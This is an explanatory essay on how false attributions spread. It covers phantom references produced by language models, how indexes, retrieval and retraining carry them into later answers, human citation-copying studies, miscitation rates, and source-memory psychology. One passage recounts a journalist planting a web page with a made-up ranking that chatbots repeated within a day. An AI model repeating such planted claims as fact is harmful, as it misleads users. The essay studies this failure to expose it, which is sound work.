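# How false attributions spread through text that AI models write and learn from

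## What a false attribution is and how text returns to the models

A false attribution is a statement that wrongly credits a claim, a text or a finding to a source. The source may not exist, may not say what the statement credits to it, or may not be where the words came from. People have long made such errors. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make them too, in fluent prose and neatly formatted reference lists, and some of that text ends up in journals, reports and web pages. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of research papers in 2025. Companies train later models on published text, and chatbots search the web while they answer, so one model's false attribution can reappear in another's answer.

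### The parts of an attribution

An attribution has three parts: a claim, a source, and the assertion that the source supports the claim. Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right. For example, a writer can falsely attribute a true claim to a source that doesn't support it, or correctly attribute a false claim to a source that contains the mistake.

Suppose that in 2015 a researcher named Lena Ortmann published "Word Recall after Night Shifts" in the *Journal of Ward Studies*, and found that nurses remembered fewer words from a list after a night shift than after a day shift. Ortmann, the journal, the finding and the examples in the table are fictitious.

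| What goes wrong | Made-up example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | "Ortmann and Vey showed in 'Nocturnal Work and Memory Loss' that nurses forget more at night." Nobody wrote such a paper. | A search for the title |
| The source is real but its details are wrong | "Ortmann, 'Word Recall after Night Shifts', *Journal of Nursing Memory*, 2017." The journal and the year are wrong. | A comparison with the publisher's record |
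| The source is real but does not say it | "Ortmann showed in 2015 that night shifts cause dementia." The paper tested recall of a word list. | Reading the paper |
| A real statement goes to the wrong person | "Tomas Reikl discovered that nurses recall fewer words after night shifts." Reikl, a better-known sleep researcher, never studied nurses. | Tracing the finding to its first appearance |

A phantom reference cites a publication that does not exist, while a miscitation cites a real publication for a claim it does not support. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) treats a phantom reference as an implicit declaration that a finding exists and supports the argument. On that view, it misleads readers about the evidence as well as the title.

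A reference to a real work with wrong details can be hard to tell from an invented one. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of his 2021 preprint, a paper posted online without a journal's review. But the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, which never published the work, and its DOI, the identifier that should lead to a publication, did not lead to the preprint.

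*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes real sources cited with wrong details from sources that don't exist, but researchers who count false references use different criteria. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) check whether the title, authors, identifier, venue and year match the scholarly record, and a single wrong field makes the whole reference fake. They allow for variant spellings of names and for differences between a preprint and its published version. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, counts a reference only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and some of the details are verifiably fabricated. Zhao and colleagues look only for titles that do not exist. A reference with a real title and entirely wrong authors is therefore fake by the *CiteAudit* rule but would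 normally pass the title check, which is one reason published counts are hard to compare.

None of these checks catches a miscitation, because every field of the reference can be correct, so somebody has to read the source. Zhao and colleagues describe miscitation as more common than phantom references and harder to detect, though their audit did not measure it.

### What a model knows and what it looks up

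A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. *Pretraining* sets the values of the weights. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, chunks that are often only a few characters long, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually follows. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) that it trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that Anthropic's own crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026.

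*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as examples of good answers. It is part of what Anthropic calls post-training, which also uses human reviewers' ratings of competing answers to adjust the model's weights. Fine-tuning mainly changes how a model answers, but it can also add facts.

A model's *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can state from its weights alone. Anthropic explains that its models do not store text as a database would and cannot consult the training text once training ends. They can still sometimes reproduce passages, and Anthropic removes repeated passages before training partly to make this less likely.

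Without a search tool, a model writes a reference as it writes any other sentence, one token at a time. Naddaf and Quill examine a phantom reference that an AI system produced in a 2025 study. The cited paper did not exist, but the first author listed had published on the topic, and the co-authors had published with that person. The volume number fit the year, the page range fit the volume, and the DOI began like others from that journal. Each piece was a likely continuation of the pieces before it.

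*Retrieval* gives a model information that its weights lack, without changing the weights. When a user asks a question, software searches the web or a database and adds the documents it finds to the model's input, alongside the question. The model can then copy a reference from a document, so it has much less need to guess, but if the document contains a false reference, the model can copy that too.

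### Two things that "confident" can mean

People often call a chatbot's false references confident, and in one sense this describes their wording. "Ortmann showed in 2015" is more confident wording than "there may have been a study by someone called Ortmann." A bibliography entry contains almost no hedging, because citation styles have no place for a doubtful author or a tentative page number.

A model can also be confident in the sense that it assigns nearly all the probability to one continuation. That continuation can still be false, since a volume number, for example, can be highly probable simply because it fits the year.

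A model's stated confidence and its internal confidence agree only loosely. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 publicly available models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. They asked each model to answer and to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, then compared the rating with the probability the model had assigned to its chosen answer. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. The researchers note that the internal probability is not a fully reliable measure either, since it can also be too high.

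*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds that the confidence people read into hedging words does not match the model's confidence in the corresponding output. Readers therefore can't conclude from the lack of hedging around a reference that the model "knew" it. They would want *calibration*, which means that stated confidence agrees with how often the statements prove right.

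### The loop

The loop begins when a model writes a misattribution and somebody publishes it. In the dental case, Brett Duane, a co-author of the paper, told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested the corrupted reference, which had slipped in during drafting. He also said the authors had used ChatGPT to find possible references and had independently verified them all. Cabanac reported the error in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March.

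Indexes collect the reference next, and they can do so well before any correction, as the alert to Cabanac shows. Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, extracts the references from the papers it holds and tries to match each one to a work it knows. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, writes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when the match fails, Google Scholar may create a bare entry from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION". The entry has no abstract and usually no link, but it accumulates citations as an ordinary paper does. Such entries are useful for print-only books and other real works that the search engine cannot reach, but they can also give a phantom reference a listing. Tay suspects that several papers must cite the phantom before that happens.

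Other indexes seem to handle unmatched references more carefully, but they also contain errors. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) traces some false references to bad database records that authors used in good faith. One Semantic Scholar record was missing the last three words of a title, and Google Scholar listed a paper that does not exist.

AI companies run their own crawlers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses one to gather text for training and another for search, and ChatGPT can also visit a page when a user's question calls for it. If a website allows both crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Anthropic likewise has separate bots for training, for search and for pages that users ask about. The same page can therefore appear in a chatbot's search results and later be used to train a model.

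From there the misattribution has three ways into a later answer.

**Retrieval** is the quickest route. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, put a page on a little-visited personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It placed him first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. The experiment shows how quickly retrieval can spread a claim, but it is not in itself a case of misattribution, because the ranking did appear on Germain's page and could be accurately attributed to it. Planted pages don't always succeed. A Business Insider journalist tried to claim first place with a rival page and failed. Germain thinks this was probably because other pages had repeated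 the original ranking by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

The same thing happens with references. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a paper that does not exist. ChatGPT answered that the paper was real and pointed to a page in another journal where it had been cited. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, using a social media post that exposed it, but the result varied with the wording of the question.

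**Retraining** takes longer, because the text can return only when a new model is released. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 as the end of its training data. Its successor came out on September 1, with training data that ends in June 2026 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. A phantom reference that first appeared in March 2026 could therefore be in the weights of the September model but not the June one. Older models also stay in use. In September, Anthropic still offered Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data ends in July 2025 according to its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*.

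Corrections are delayed in the same way. Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, and a correction that a journal prints in autumn 2026 can reach the model's answers only through retrieval or user input.

Some training text is never published. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists text written by other models among the training material, along with chats from users who allow it. A false reference in such text could reach the next model without appearing on a web page, unless the company's filters removed it.

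**Human copying** is the remaining way that false references return to the models. Researchers often manage references in BibTeX, a format that software turns into a bibliography. Tay cites a small survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 per cent said they paste BibTeX entries without checking them. The habit matters because copying a phantom reference puts it in front of readers and adds another copy where search tools and crawlers will find it.

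### Invention and inheritance

Two identical false references can have different histories. A model *invents* a misattribution when it produces one that was in neither its training text nor the documents it was given. A model or a person *inherits* a misattribution by repeating one from something they read or, for a model, were trained on. If ChatGPT made up the details of Cabanac's reference, it invented them, and a dentist who copied them from the journal would inherit them. ChatGPT inherited an error when it relied on a journal page to say that Tay's phantom was real. That phantom may well have begun with a person. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, although Tay warns that these papers are so poor that even their dates may be wrong.

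Readers can rarely tell from the output alone whether a model invented a false attribution or copied it. To establish that the model invented it, an investigator has to search the training text and the retrieved documents for an earlier copy, but companies seldom give outsiders access to their full training text. Finding the same false title in the output of two models doesn't prove that either copied it, because models that learned from similar text could invent the same plausible title independently.

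Invention and inheritance need different remedies. To reduce invention, a developer can give the model a way to look references up or train it to respond that it has none. Inheritance can occur even when a model works well, because an accurate report of a contaminated page is still false, and the model may assign the false attribution a high probability because many pages repeat it. The remedy for inheritance has to address the text itself, through corrected indexes, filtered training data, or *provenance*, a record of where a text came from and what has happened to it since. As Tay observes, even if models stopped inventing references, search tools could still find the existing phantoms.

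Researchers disagree about how much models pick up false references through training rather than retrieval. Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn today's false references from the open-access papers in their training data. They cite work on model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. But a general decline is different from the survival of a particular false reference. Tay thinks such references are too small a fraction of the training data to reliably influence what a model writes, but knows of no direct test. Tay proposes checking whether models produce phantom references known to be old more often than their frequency in the literature would predict.

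## How citation errors spread among human authors

Scientists were copying references from one another long before language models existed, and repeated typing errors are evidence of this. If two papers cite an article with the same wrong page number, the later author probably copied the reference, either from the earlier paper or from another with the same error. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) used repeated misprints to estimate how many authors take their references from the original publication.

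### Misprints as tracers

Simkin and Roychowdhury chose twelve famous physics papers, because only heavily cited papers have enough misprinted citations to count. One was a 1973 paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless. In late 2002 the ISI database, an index of scientific papers and their references, listed 4,301 citations to it. Simkin and Roychowdhury compared the volume, page and year in each citation with the correct ones. They found errors in 196 citations but only 45 distinct misprints. The most common, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times.

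Of the 196 faulty citations, then, 45 introduced an error and 151 repeated one. The simplest estimate treats the 151 as copied and gives the other 45 the benefit of the doubt, as if those authors had all gone to the original. The share of citers who did so, R, is then

R = D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

This reasoning has a gap, because people who copy a reference can also mistype it, so some of the 45 may have been copiers too. The formula still holds if copiers and non-copiers are equally likely to mistype a reference. Authors repeated each distinct misprint 151/45 ≈ 3.4 times on average. They could not tell a misprinted reference from a correct one, so they presumably copied correct ones at the same rate. That gives about 3.4 copies for each citation taken from the original, so about one citation in 4.4, or 23 per cent, was not copied.

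A small correction remains. The figure of 3.4 leaves out copies in which the copier made a fresh mistake, since these count as new misprints. Allowing for them gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = (45/196) × (4,105/4,256) ≈ 0.22

The corrected values of R for the twelve papers range from 0.11 to 0.58. Simkin and Roychowdhury also ran computer simulations that account for the limited number of citations to each paper. Assuming that R is the same for all twelve, they estimate that it is about 0.18, with a 95 per cent probability that it is below 0.34. They conclude that scientists copy about 70 to 90 per cent of their citations from other reference lists.

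They tested several other explanations for the repeats. Some authors had repeated their own misprints or a co-author's, and excluding these cases raises the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 0.23 to 0.29. Some slips, such as swapping two digits, are also more likely than others, so two people could make the same one independently. But a typical reference has more than fifty likely misprints. If the most common one had a one in fifty chance, it should have appeared about four times among the 196 misprinted citations, not 78. The database also introduced errors. Of 88 supposedly misprinted citations that they looked up in the citing articles, 16 were correct.

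These checks don't undermine the evidence that copying is widespread, but the twelve papers are a poor sample of science as a whole. A famous paper's details are easy to copy because it appears in many reference lists, while an author is more likely to come across an obscure paper directly. Simkin and Roychowdhury's calculation suggests that when a paper has ten citations, about four of the people citing it have consulted it.

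### How copying multiplies a small error rate

In their copying model, each new author finds the reference in a paper that already cites the work, then takes the details from the original with probability R or copies them from the citing paper with probability 1 − R. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability M.

A new citation is therefore wrong if its author makes a fresh error, or if the author makes none but faithfully copies a reference that was already wrong. Once the share of wrong citations, T/N, has settled at a constant level, it must satisfy

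T/N = M + (1 − R)(1 − M)(T/N)

Solving for T/N gives the long-run result:

T/N = M/(R + M − RM)

The table illustrates the formula with calculated values, not measurements. M is assumed to be 0.01, so each author has a one per cent chance of making a new misprint. The last column uses Simkin and Roychowdhury's version for a limited number of citations, which multiplies the long-run share by 1 − 1/N^(R + M − RM) because they assume the first citation is correct.

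| Share of authors who go to the original (R) | Misprinted in the long run | Misprinted after 4,301 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.05 | 16.8% | 6.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 8.0% |

Authors are equally careless in every row. The rows differ only in how often authors check the original, which also keeps older errors from reaching anyone who later copies their citation. The last column shows that errors accumulate slowly. Even if nobody checked, about 92 per cent of citations would still be correct after 4,301 of them.

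In this model, the more copies a misprint has, the more likely the next author is to pick it up. A few misprints therefore become common while most stay rare, as in the Kosterlitz and Thouless data. Misprints can also make an index list papers that nobody wrote. Simkin and Roychowdhury worked with a dataset of citations to the journal *Physical Review D* that seemed to cover 24,295 papers. They later found that 5,735 of these were misprinted references to real papers, with an average of about three citations each.

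### Does copying a reference mean not reading the paper?

Simkin and Roychowdhury first reported the misprint data in 2002. They state in the abstract of *Read before you cite!* that only about 20 per cent of citers read the original. Critics objected that someone can read a paper carefully and still copy its reference from another list to save time.

The 2002 paper answers that before the internet, copying a reference took almost as much effort as typing it from the original, so people who had the original at hand gained little by copying. It adds that anyone who found the original through a misprinted reference would probably have noticed the mistake. Both points are plausible, but neither is based on evidence about what people read, and *Theory of citing* concedes that the link between copying and not reading has not been rigorously proved.

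The 2002 paper also uses the word "reader" in an unusual sense. A footnote extends it to anyone who consulted a trusted source for the reference, including a widely used database. Someone who looked up only the database record would count as a reader, while someone who studied the article and then copied the reference from a colleague would not. The 20 per cent figure is therefore best understood as an estimate of where authors got their bibliographic details. Other writers have repeated the figure without the footnote. Tay, for example, gives it as the share of citers who actually read the papers.

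Whether the copier has read the paper makes little difference to the spread of errors, because they pass on the wrong page number either way.

A phantom reference, by contrast, has no original to take the details from, so R is zero. An author who checks a reference to a real paper can correct a wrong page number, but one who looks for a phantom can only drop the reference or keep it on trust. Those who drop it don't appear in the citation record, which shows only the people who didn't look or who kept the reference after finding nothing. The critics' objection doesn't apply here either, because nobody can have read a paper that does not exist.

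### A phantom reference from a template

Phantom references, which cite works that don't exist, are older than chatbots. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* quotes a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources behind a medical paper's reference numbers may be "occasionally even imaginary". Tay suggests that people create phantom references by misremembering a paper or merging two similar ones.

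One of the best-documented examples began as a reference that the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a bibliography. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, investigated the cited article, "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton in the *Journal of Science Communications*. Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor, noticed it in a journal's instructions to authors because the first author's name resembled a former colleague's. He could not find the article. The volume number was 163, although a real journal with nearly the same name had started only in 2002.

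By October 2017, 398 publications in the Web of Science citation index had cited a nonexistent paper attributed to Van der Geer. Nearly 90 per cent of these were conference papers, mostly from Elsevier's Procedia series. Anne-Wil Harzing, a management professor, found the probable explanation in a conference's submission template, in which authors replace the sample text with their own. The sample bibliography contained the Van der Geer reference, and some authors apparently forgot to delete it. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers had the error, but that was enough to produce hundreds of citations.

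Some papers cited the phantom in their text as well as listing it at the end. Harzing examined twelve of the most-cited papers that the index listed as citing it, and eight used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject, such as semiconductors or blood pressure. In a follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) found that the phantom's citation total had passed 500. She could open eleven of the journal articles that had cited it since the start of 2018, and again eight used it to support an unrelated claim. She guesses that numbered references hid the mismatch, and that a fault in the typesetting software perhaps contributed. For example, if the sample entry stays at the top of a bibliography, a "1" in the text that was meant for the author's own first source points to the phantom instead.

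Hundreds of identical false references can therefore appear without each author copying from the last. Here most authors probably got the reference from the same template, but an investigator who saw only the finished papers could easily conclude that they had copied it from one another.

### How often the source fails to support the claim

Researchers count miscitations by comparing each claim with its source. In medicine they call this checking "quotation accuracy", even when the author only paraphrases.

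Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations. They estimate that 16.9 per cent were wrong in some way (95 per cent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). Major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all, made up 8.0 per cent of all citations. One author wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. Minor errors made up 7.8 per cent. In one of these, the author wrote "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

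The total also includes secondary citations, in which an author credits a review article with a finding that the review took from another source. The claim may be true and the review may well contain it, but the credit goes to the wrong people. Eighteen of the studies counted these, with a combined estimate of 5.3 per cent. The figure for major errors is therefore the closest match to miscitation in the strict sense.

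Error rates vary widely between the studies. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent. Judging whether a source supports a claim also takes some interpretation, although raters agreed well in the seven studies that reported agreement.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier analysis by the same two researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a much higher total of 25.4 per cent. The new analysis allows for repeated citations, because many studies report how many references they checked but not how often each paper cited them. Applied to the 28 studies in the old analysis, the new method gives 17.0 per cent, so the lower total doesn't show that authors became more careful. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over time in citations published from 1984 to 2022. Nearly all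 of that period came before ChatGPT, so their new estimate is a useful baseline for human error.

Psychology seems to have a similar problem. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which about 19 per cent of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the earlier research entirely.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

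An error rate doesn't show what happens after a miscitation appears. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) followed a single medical claim through the literature. Many papers stated that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages them. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist, collected every English-language paper in the PubMed index that discussed whether the protein and its precursors are abnormally present in patients' muscle. The papers formed a network of 242, joined by 675 citations.

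He describes three ways in which citation gave the claim more authority than the data justified.

**Citation bias** means systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. The ten most important papers in the network as evidence were those that reported original data on the question. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. In a simulation, Greenberg added the critical findings wherever a paper had stated the claim as true. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities, using a method similar to how search engines rank web pages.

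**Amplification** means that support for a claim grows through citations to papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to the next. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, but supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. One review article lay on 63 per cent of the paths, and four reviews by one research group together accounted for 95 per cent.

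Greenberg uses **invention** to mean creating a fact through citation, whether deliberately or through carelessness. The cited papers exist, unlike the sources that a language model makes up. One form of invention is changing what a source means. One paper found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Within ten years, those three citations were part of 7,848 supportive citation paths.

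Greenberg's clearest example of invention concerns timing. Beta amyloid is a better candidate for the cause of the disease if it builds up before other damage appears in the muscle. An early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it as stating that the deposits precede other damage, although no new experiment had been done in between. The later paper turned a possibility into a finding by leaving out "may", a change Greenberg calls *citation transmutation*.

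The idea appeared as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations. Nine of those citations led to papers that contained no statement about timing. The supposed fact also appeared in funding applications. One proposal to the US National Institutes of Health used the early build-up of the protein to justify its research plan and cited two papers. The first had offered the idea only as a hypothesis, and the second called it likely based on the first.

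Greenberg suggests that the field may have been in an information cascade, in which people adopt the prevailing view instead of relying on what they know themselves. Many authors may never have seen the critical data, since no review article mentioned them. The study covers only one claim, and sorting statements into hypothesis and fact requires judgement. Greenberg also didn't test whether beta amyloid damages muscle, so the claim could be true even though the citations made it look better established than it was.

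### Distortion from one paper to the next

Chen and colleagues looked for a similar drift across many fields. They extracted about 13 million sentences in which a paper reports a result from a single cited source. Software compared each sentence with the results and conclusions of the cited paper and gave the closest match a *fidelity* score from 1, for completely different claims, to 5, for identical ones. Most scores were around 3.5. Fidelity was higher when the cited paper was recent, free to read or in the citing authors' own field.

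To test whether people pick up distortions from one another, the researchers compared about 50,000 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from the same original, and they matched in year and field, but one also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the original. Fidelity was 0.06 points lower on average in the papers that cited an intermediary, and it tended to be lower when the intermediary had been less faithful. Chen and colleagues call this the "telephone effect", after the game in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person.

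The difference of 0.06 on a five-point scale is evidence of a slight average drift, but the comparison can't establish its cause with certainty. Authors who cite an intermediary may differ in other ways from those who don't, and they may not have read the intermediary they cite. A low score can also reflect a broader summary of the same work rather than an error, and the result doesn't show how often authors miscite.

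Individual errors can be serious even when the average is small. Chen and colleagues give the example of a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with opioids. Other publications had cited it more than 600 times by 2017, but fewer than 20 per cent of them mentioned the hospital setting. Without that detail, the letter seemed to show that opioid prescriptions were safe in general.

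Papers that misquote a source can also err in the same direction. *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies*, a review of surgical research, traces how later papers cited an analysis that found no significant link between an object's size and the failure of attempts to remove it without surgery. Four papers misquoted the analysis, each presenting non-significant results of this kind as predictors of failure. One of the four also misreported a 10-centimetre measurement of the object as its distance from the anus. Three other papers reported the analysis correctly.

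Authors do not always name the intermediary they relied on. Liu, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework*, searched for this hidden borrowing in research on a class of cancer drugs. They compared pairs of papers that cite the same original and flagged a pair if the citing sentences were very similar and the papers shared at least ten references. They flagged 6,165 of about 2.1 million pairs, or 0.3 per cent. Experts agreed with the software on 85 of 100 sampled cases. The percentage does not measure how many authors borrow this way, because each paper belongs to many pairs and the test misses authors who reword thoroughly.

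Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of frequently cited biomedical papers, in which about a fifth of the inaccurate citations belonged to existing chains of error. By contrast, 151 of the 196 misprinted citations to Kosterlitz and Thouless (77 per cent) repeated an earlier misprint. The two figures come from different fields and methods, so the gap may not reflect a real difference in how the errors spread. One possible reason for the gap is that a wrong page number stays the same when copied, whereas authors usually reword a claim, which can introduce a new mistake and makes an inherited one harder to recognise.

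## How people and models lose track of sources

Authors who repeat a claim without naming the paper they took it from may have honestly forgotten where they read the claim, or may wrongly remember reading it in the original. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for decades, and some researchers now apply their theory to language models. People and models can both state far more than they can trace to a source, though for different reasons.

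### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source monitoring* is the judgement of where a remembered item came from. The standard theory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the framework's central claim that a memory usually has no label specifying whether it began as a perception, a dream or something imagined. People infer the origin from other features of the memory. Arnould, in *source monitoring framework*, explains that people tend to attribute a memory to a real event if it contains more detail about sights, times, places and feelings, and to imagination if it contains more traces of their own thinking.

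Suppose a fictitious researcher, Lena Ortmann, found that people recall fewer words after a night shift, and a nurse remembers the finding. If the nurse also remembers a graph and the staff room where the journal lay open, the nurse probably read the claim. A nurse who remembers only the claim may credit it to whoever seems a likely source, such as a famous sleep researcher.

When people forget where a statement came from, their guesses follow their expectations. In an experiment in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, some statements came from advertising and others from a trustworthy source. When participants forgot which, they tended to guess advertising. *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004) reports that source errors can also increase when people repeatedly recall items without considering where they came from.

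### Familiar names that seem famous

People can attribute a familiar item to the wrong source even when they have the information to reject that source. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, asked 64 students to read aloud a list of famous names and nonfamous ones, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half the students also listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever they heard three odd ones in a row. All the students then judged whether each name in a mix of old and new names was famous.

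Students who had read a list of nonfamous names with full attention later called 25 per cent of them famous, compared with 13 per cent of new nonfamous names. For distracted students, the figures were 25 and 14 per cent. However, the distracted students recognised only 43 per cent of the names they had read, compared with 65 per cent for the other group. The names had become just as familiar to them, but they more often failed to recognise where the familiarity came from.

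Two further experiments set familiarity against memory of the source. This time every name on the first list was nonfamous, and the researchers told the students so before the fame test, so anyone who remembered reading a name could be sure it was not famous. The distraction came during reading in one experiment, with 40 students, and during the fame test in the other, with 32.

| When students were distracted | New nonfamous names called famous | Earlier-read nonfamous names called famous |
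|---|---|---|
| Never (reading experiment) | 31% | 19% |
| While reading the names | 17% | 27% |
| Never (fame-test experiment) | 18% | 13% |
| While judging fame | 14% | 28% |

Students with full attention used their memory of the list to reject the names on it, but having read a name made distracted students more likely to call it famous. For names that students failed to recognise in the reading experiment, Jacoby and colleagues estimated that earlier reading raised the rate of false fame by 20 percentage points in both groups. Distraction therefore seems to have left familiarity intact and removed only the check that memory of the list provided.

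The last row of the table also shows that the check takes effort. Those students read the names without distraction, so they had a fair chance of remembering the list, but they were too busy to consult that memory while judging fame. The researchers excluded 11 people who missed more than a quarter of the digit targets. People who did badly on the digit task had results like the full-attention group's, perhaps because they could not stop checking the names. The finding therefore applies to people who did divide their attention. Jacoby and colleagues add that in other experiments a longer delay between reading and judging had effects similar to distraction.

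### Messages that outlive their warnings

A message from a poor source can become more persuasive over time, which psychologists call the *sleeper effect*. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* explains it using a fake news story with a warning label. At first the reader remembers both and discounts the story. Later the link between them weakens, and when the story comes to mind without the warning, the reader may believe it.

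In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants rated the credibility of product statements labelled either as advertising or as coming from a trustworthy source, then rated them again in a later test. The label strongly influenced the first ratings but had much less influence on the second. This fits the idea that people can remember a statement but forget its source. However, it doesn't show a sleeper effect in the strict sense, which requires people to believe the advertisements more over time, because credibility ratings fell on average between the two phases.

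The timing of the warning may matter too. *The continued influence effect and situation models* distinguishes people who learn early that a source is unreliable from people who learn it late. Its researchers expect early learners to build the information into their understanding of the events, and late learners to store it separately, with only a temporary link to the message. They therefore gave participants 45 minutes of other tasks before the test, which they considered long enough for the link to fade. If they are right, people are especially likely to lose track of a correction that arrives after they have absorbed a false claim, as most journal corrections do.

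### Remembering what a chatbot wrote

Chatbots create a new problem for tracking sources, because their text can look much like what their users would have written. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well 184 people could tell their own work from a chatbot's after about a week. Each participant entered five short ideas for each of eight practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the sea, and then wrote a sentence about every idea. Participants had access to a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, and this access alternated so that they produced all four combinations of human and AI work. When they had the chatbot, they had to use its text, which they could paste in and cut but not add to.

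In the later test, participants saw their 40 sentences along with 20 new ones. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had produced the idea and the wording alone or with AI. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates of how often participants were right.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
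| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Random guessing between two answers would score 50 per cent. Participants scored lower, at 37.7 per cent, because they claimed most of these chatbot ideas as their own. The test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, so people who recognised their own sentence probably inferred that the idea was theirs too. Many also said they had used writing style as a clue, which is weak evidence of where an idea came from.

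Zindulka and colleagues used a second statistical model to separate memory from guessing. The results suggest that when participants recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea only 39 per cent of the time and the source of the sentence 62 per cent of the time. Otherwise they guessed, tending to credit themselves with the ideas and the chatbot with the sentences.

Participants' confidence poorly predicted these errors. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for chatbot ideas they had put into their own words, about five points lower than for work they had done entirely alone. For these reworded ideas, higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.09). An author declaring months later what a chatbot contributed to a paper relies on the same kind of memory, although the experiment tested ideas and sentences rather than references.

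### Why training leaves no source label

A language model's trouble with sources starts earlier, while it learns. During pretraining, software adjusts the weights after each batch of documents. In its simplest form, the adjustment for a batch of B documents is

Δθ = −η × (1/B) × (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇L_B)

Here θ is the model's weights and η is a small step size. L₁ is the prediction error on the first document, the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over all its tokens. ∇L₁ lists how that error would change with each weight. The software averages these lists over the documents in a batch and uses the average to update the weights. The next batch then changes the same weights again.

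The average does not preserve its parts, just as a total of 12 could come from 5 and 7 or from 4 and 8. The error also depends only on the text. Suppose Ortmann's paper, a textbook and a forum post all contain the same sentence about night shifts, preceded by the same words. At a given point in training, the error on that sentence contributes the same adjustment whichever document it comes from. The model gets better at predicting the sentence, but its weights contain no separate entry for who published it.

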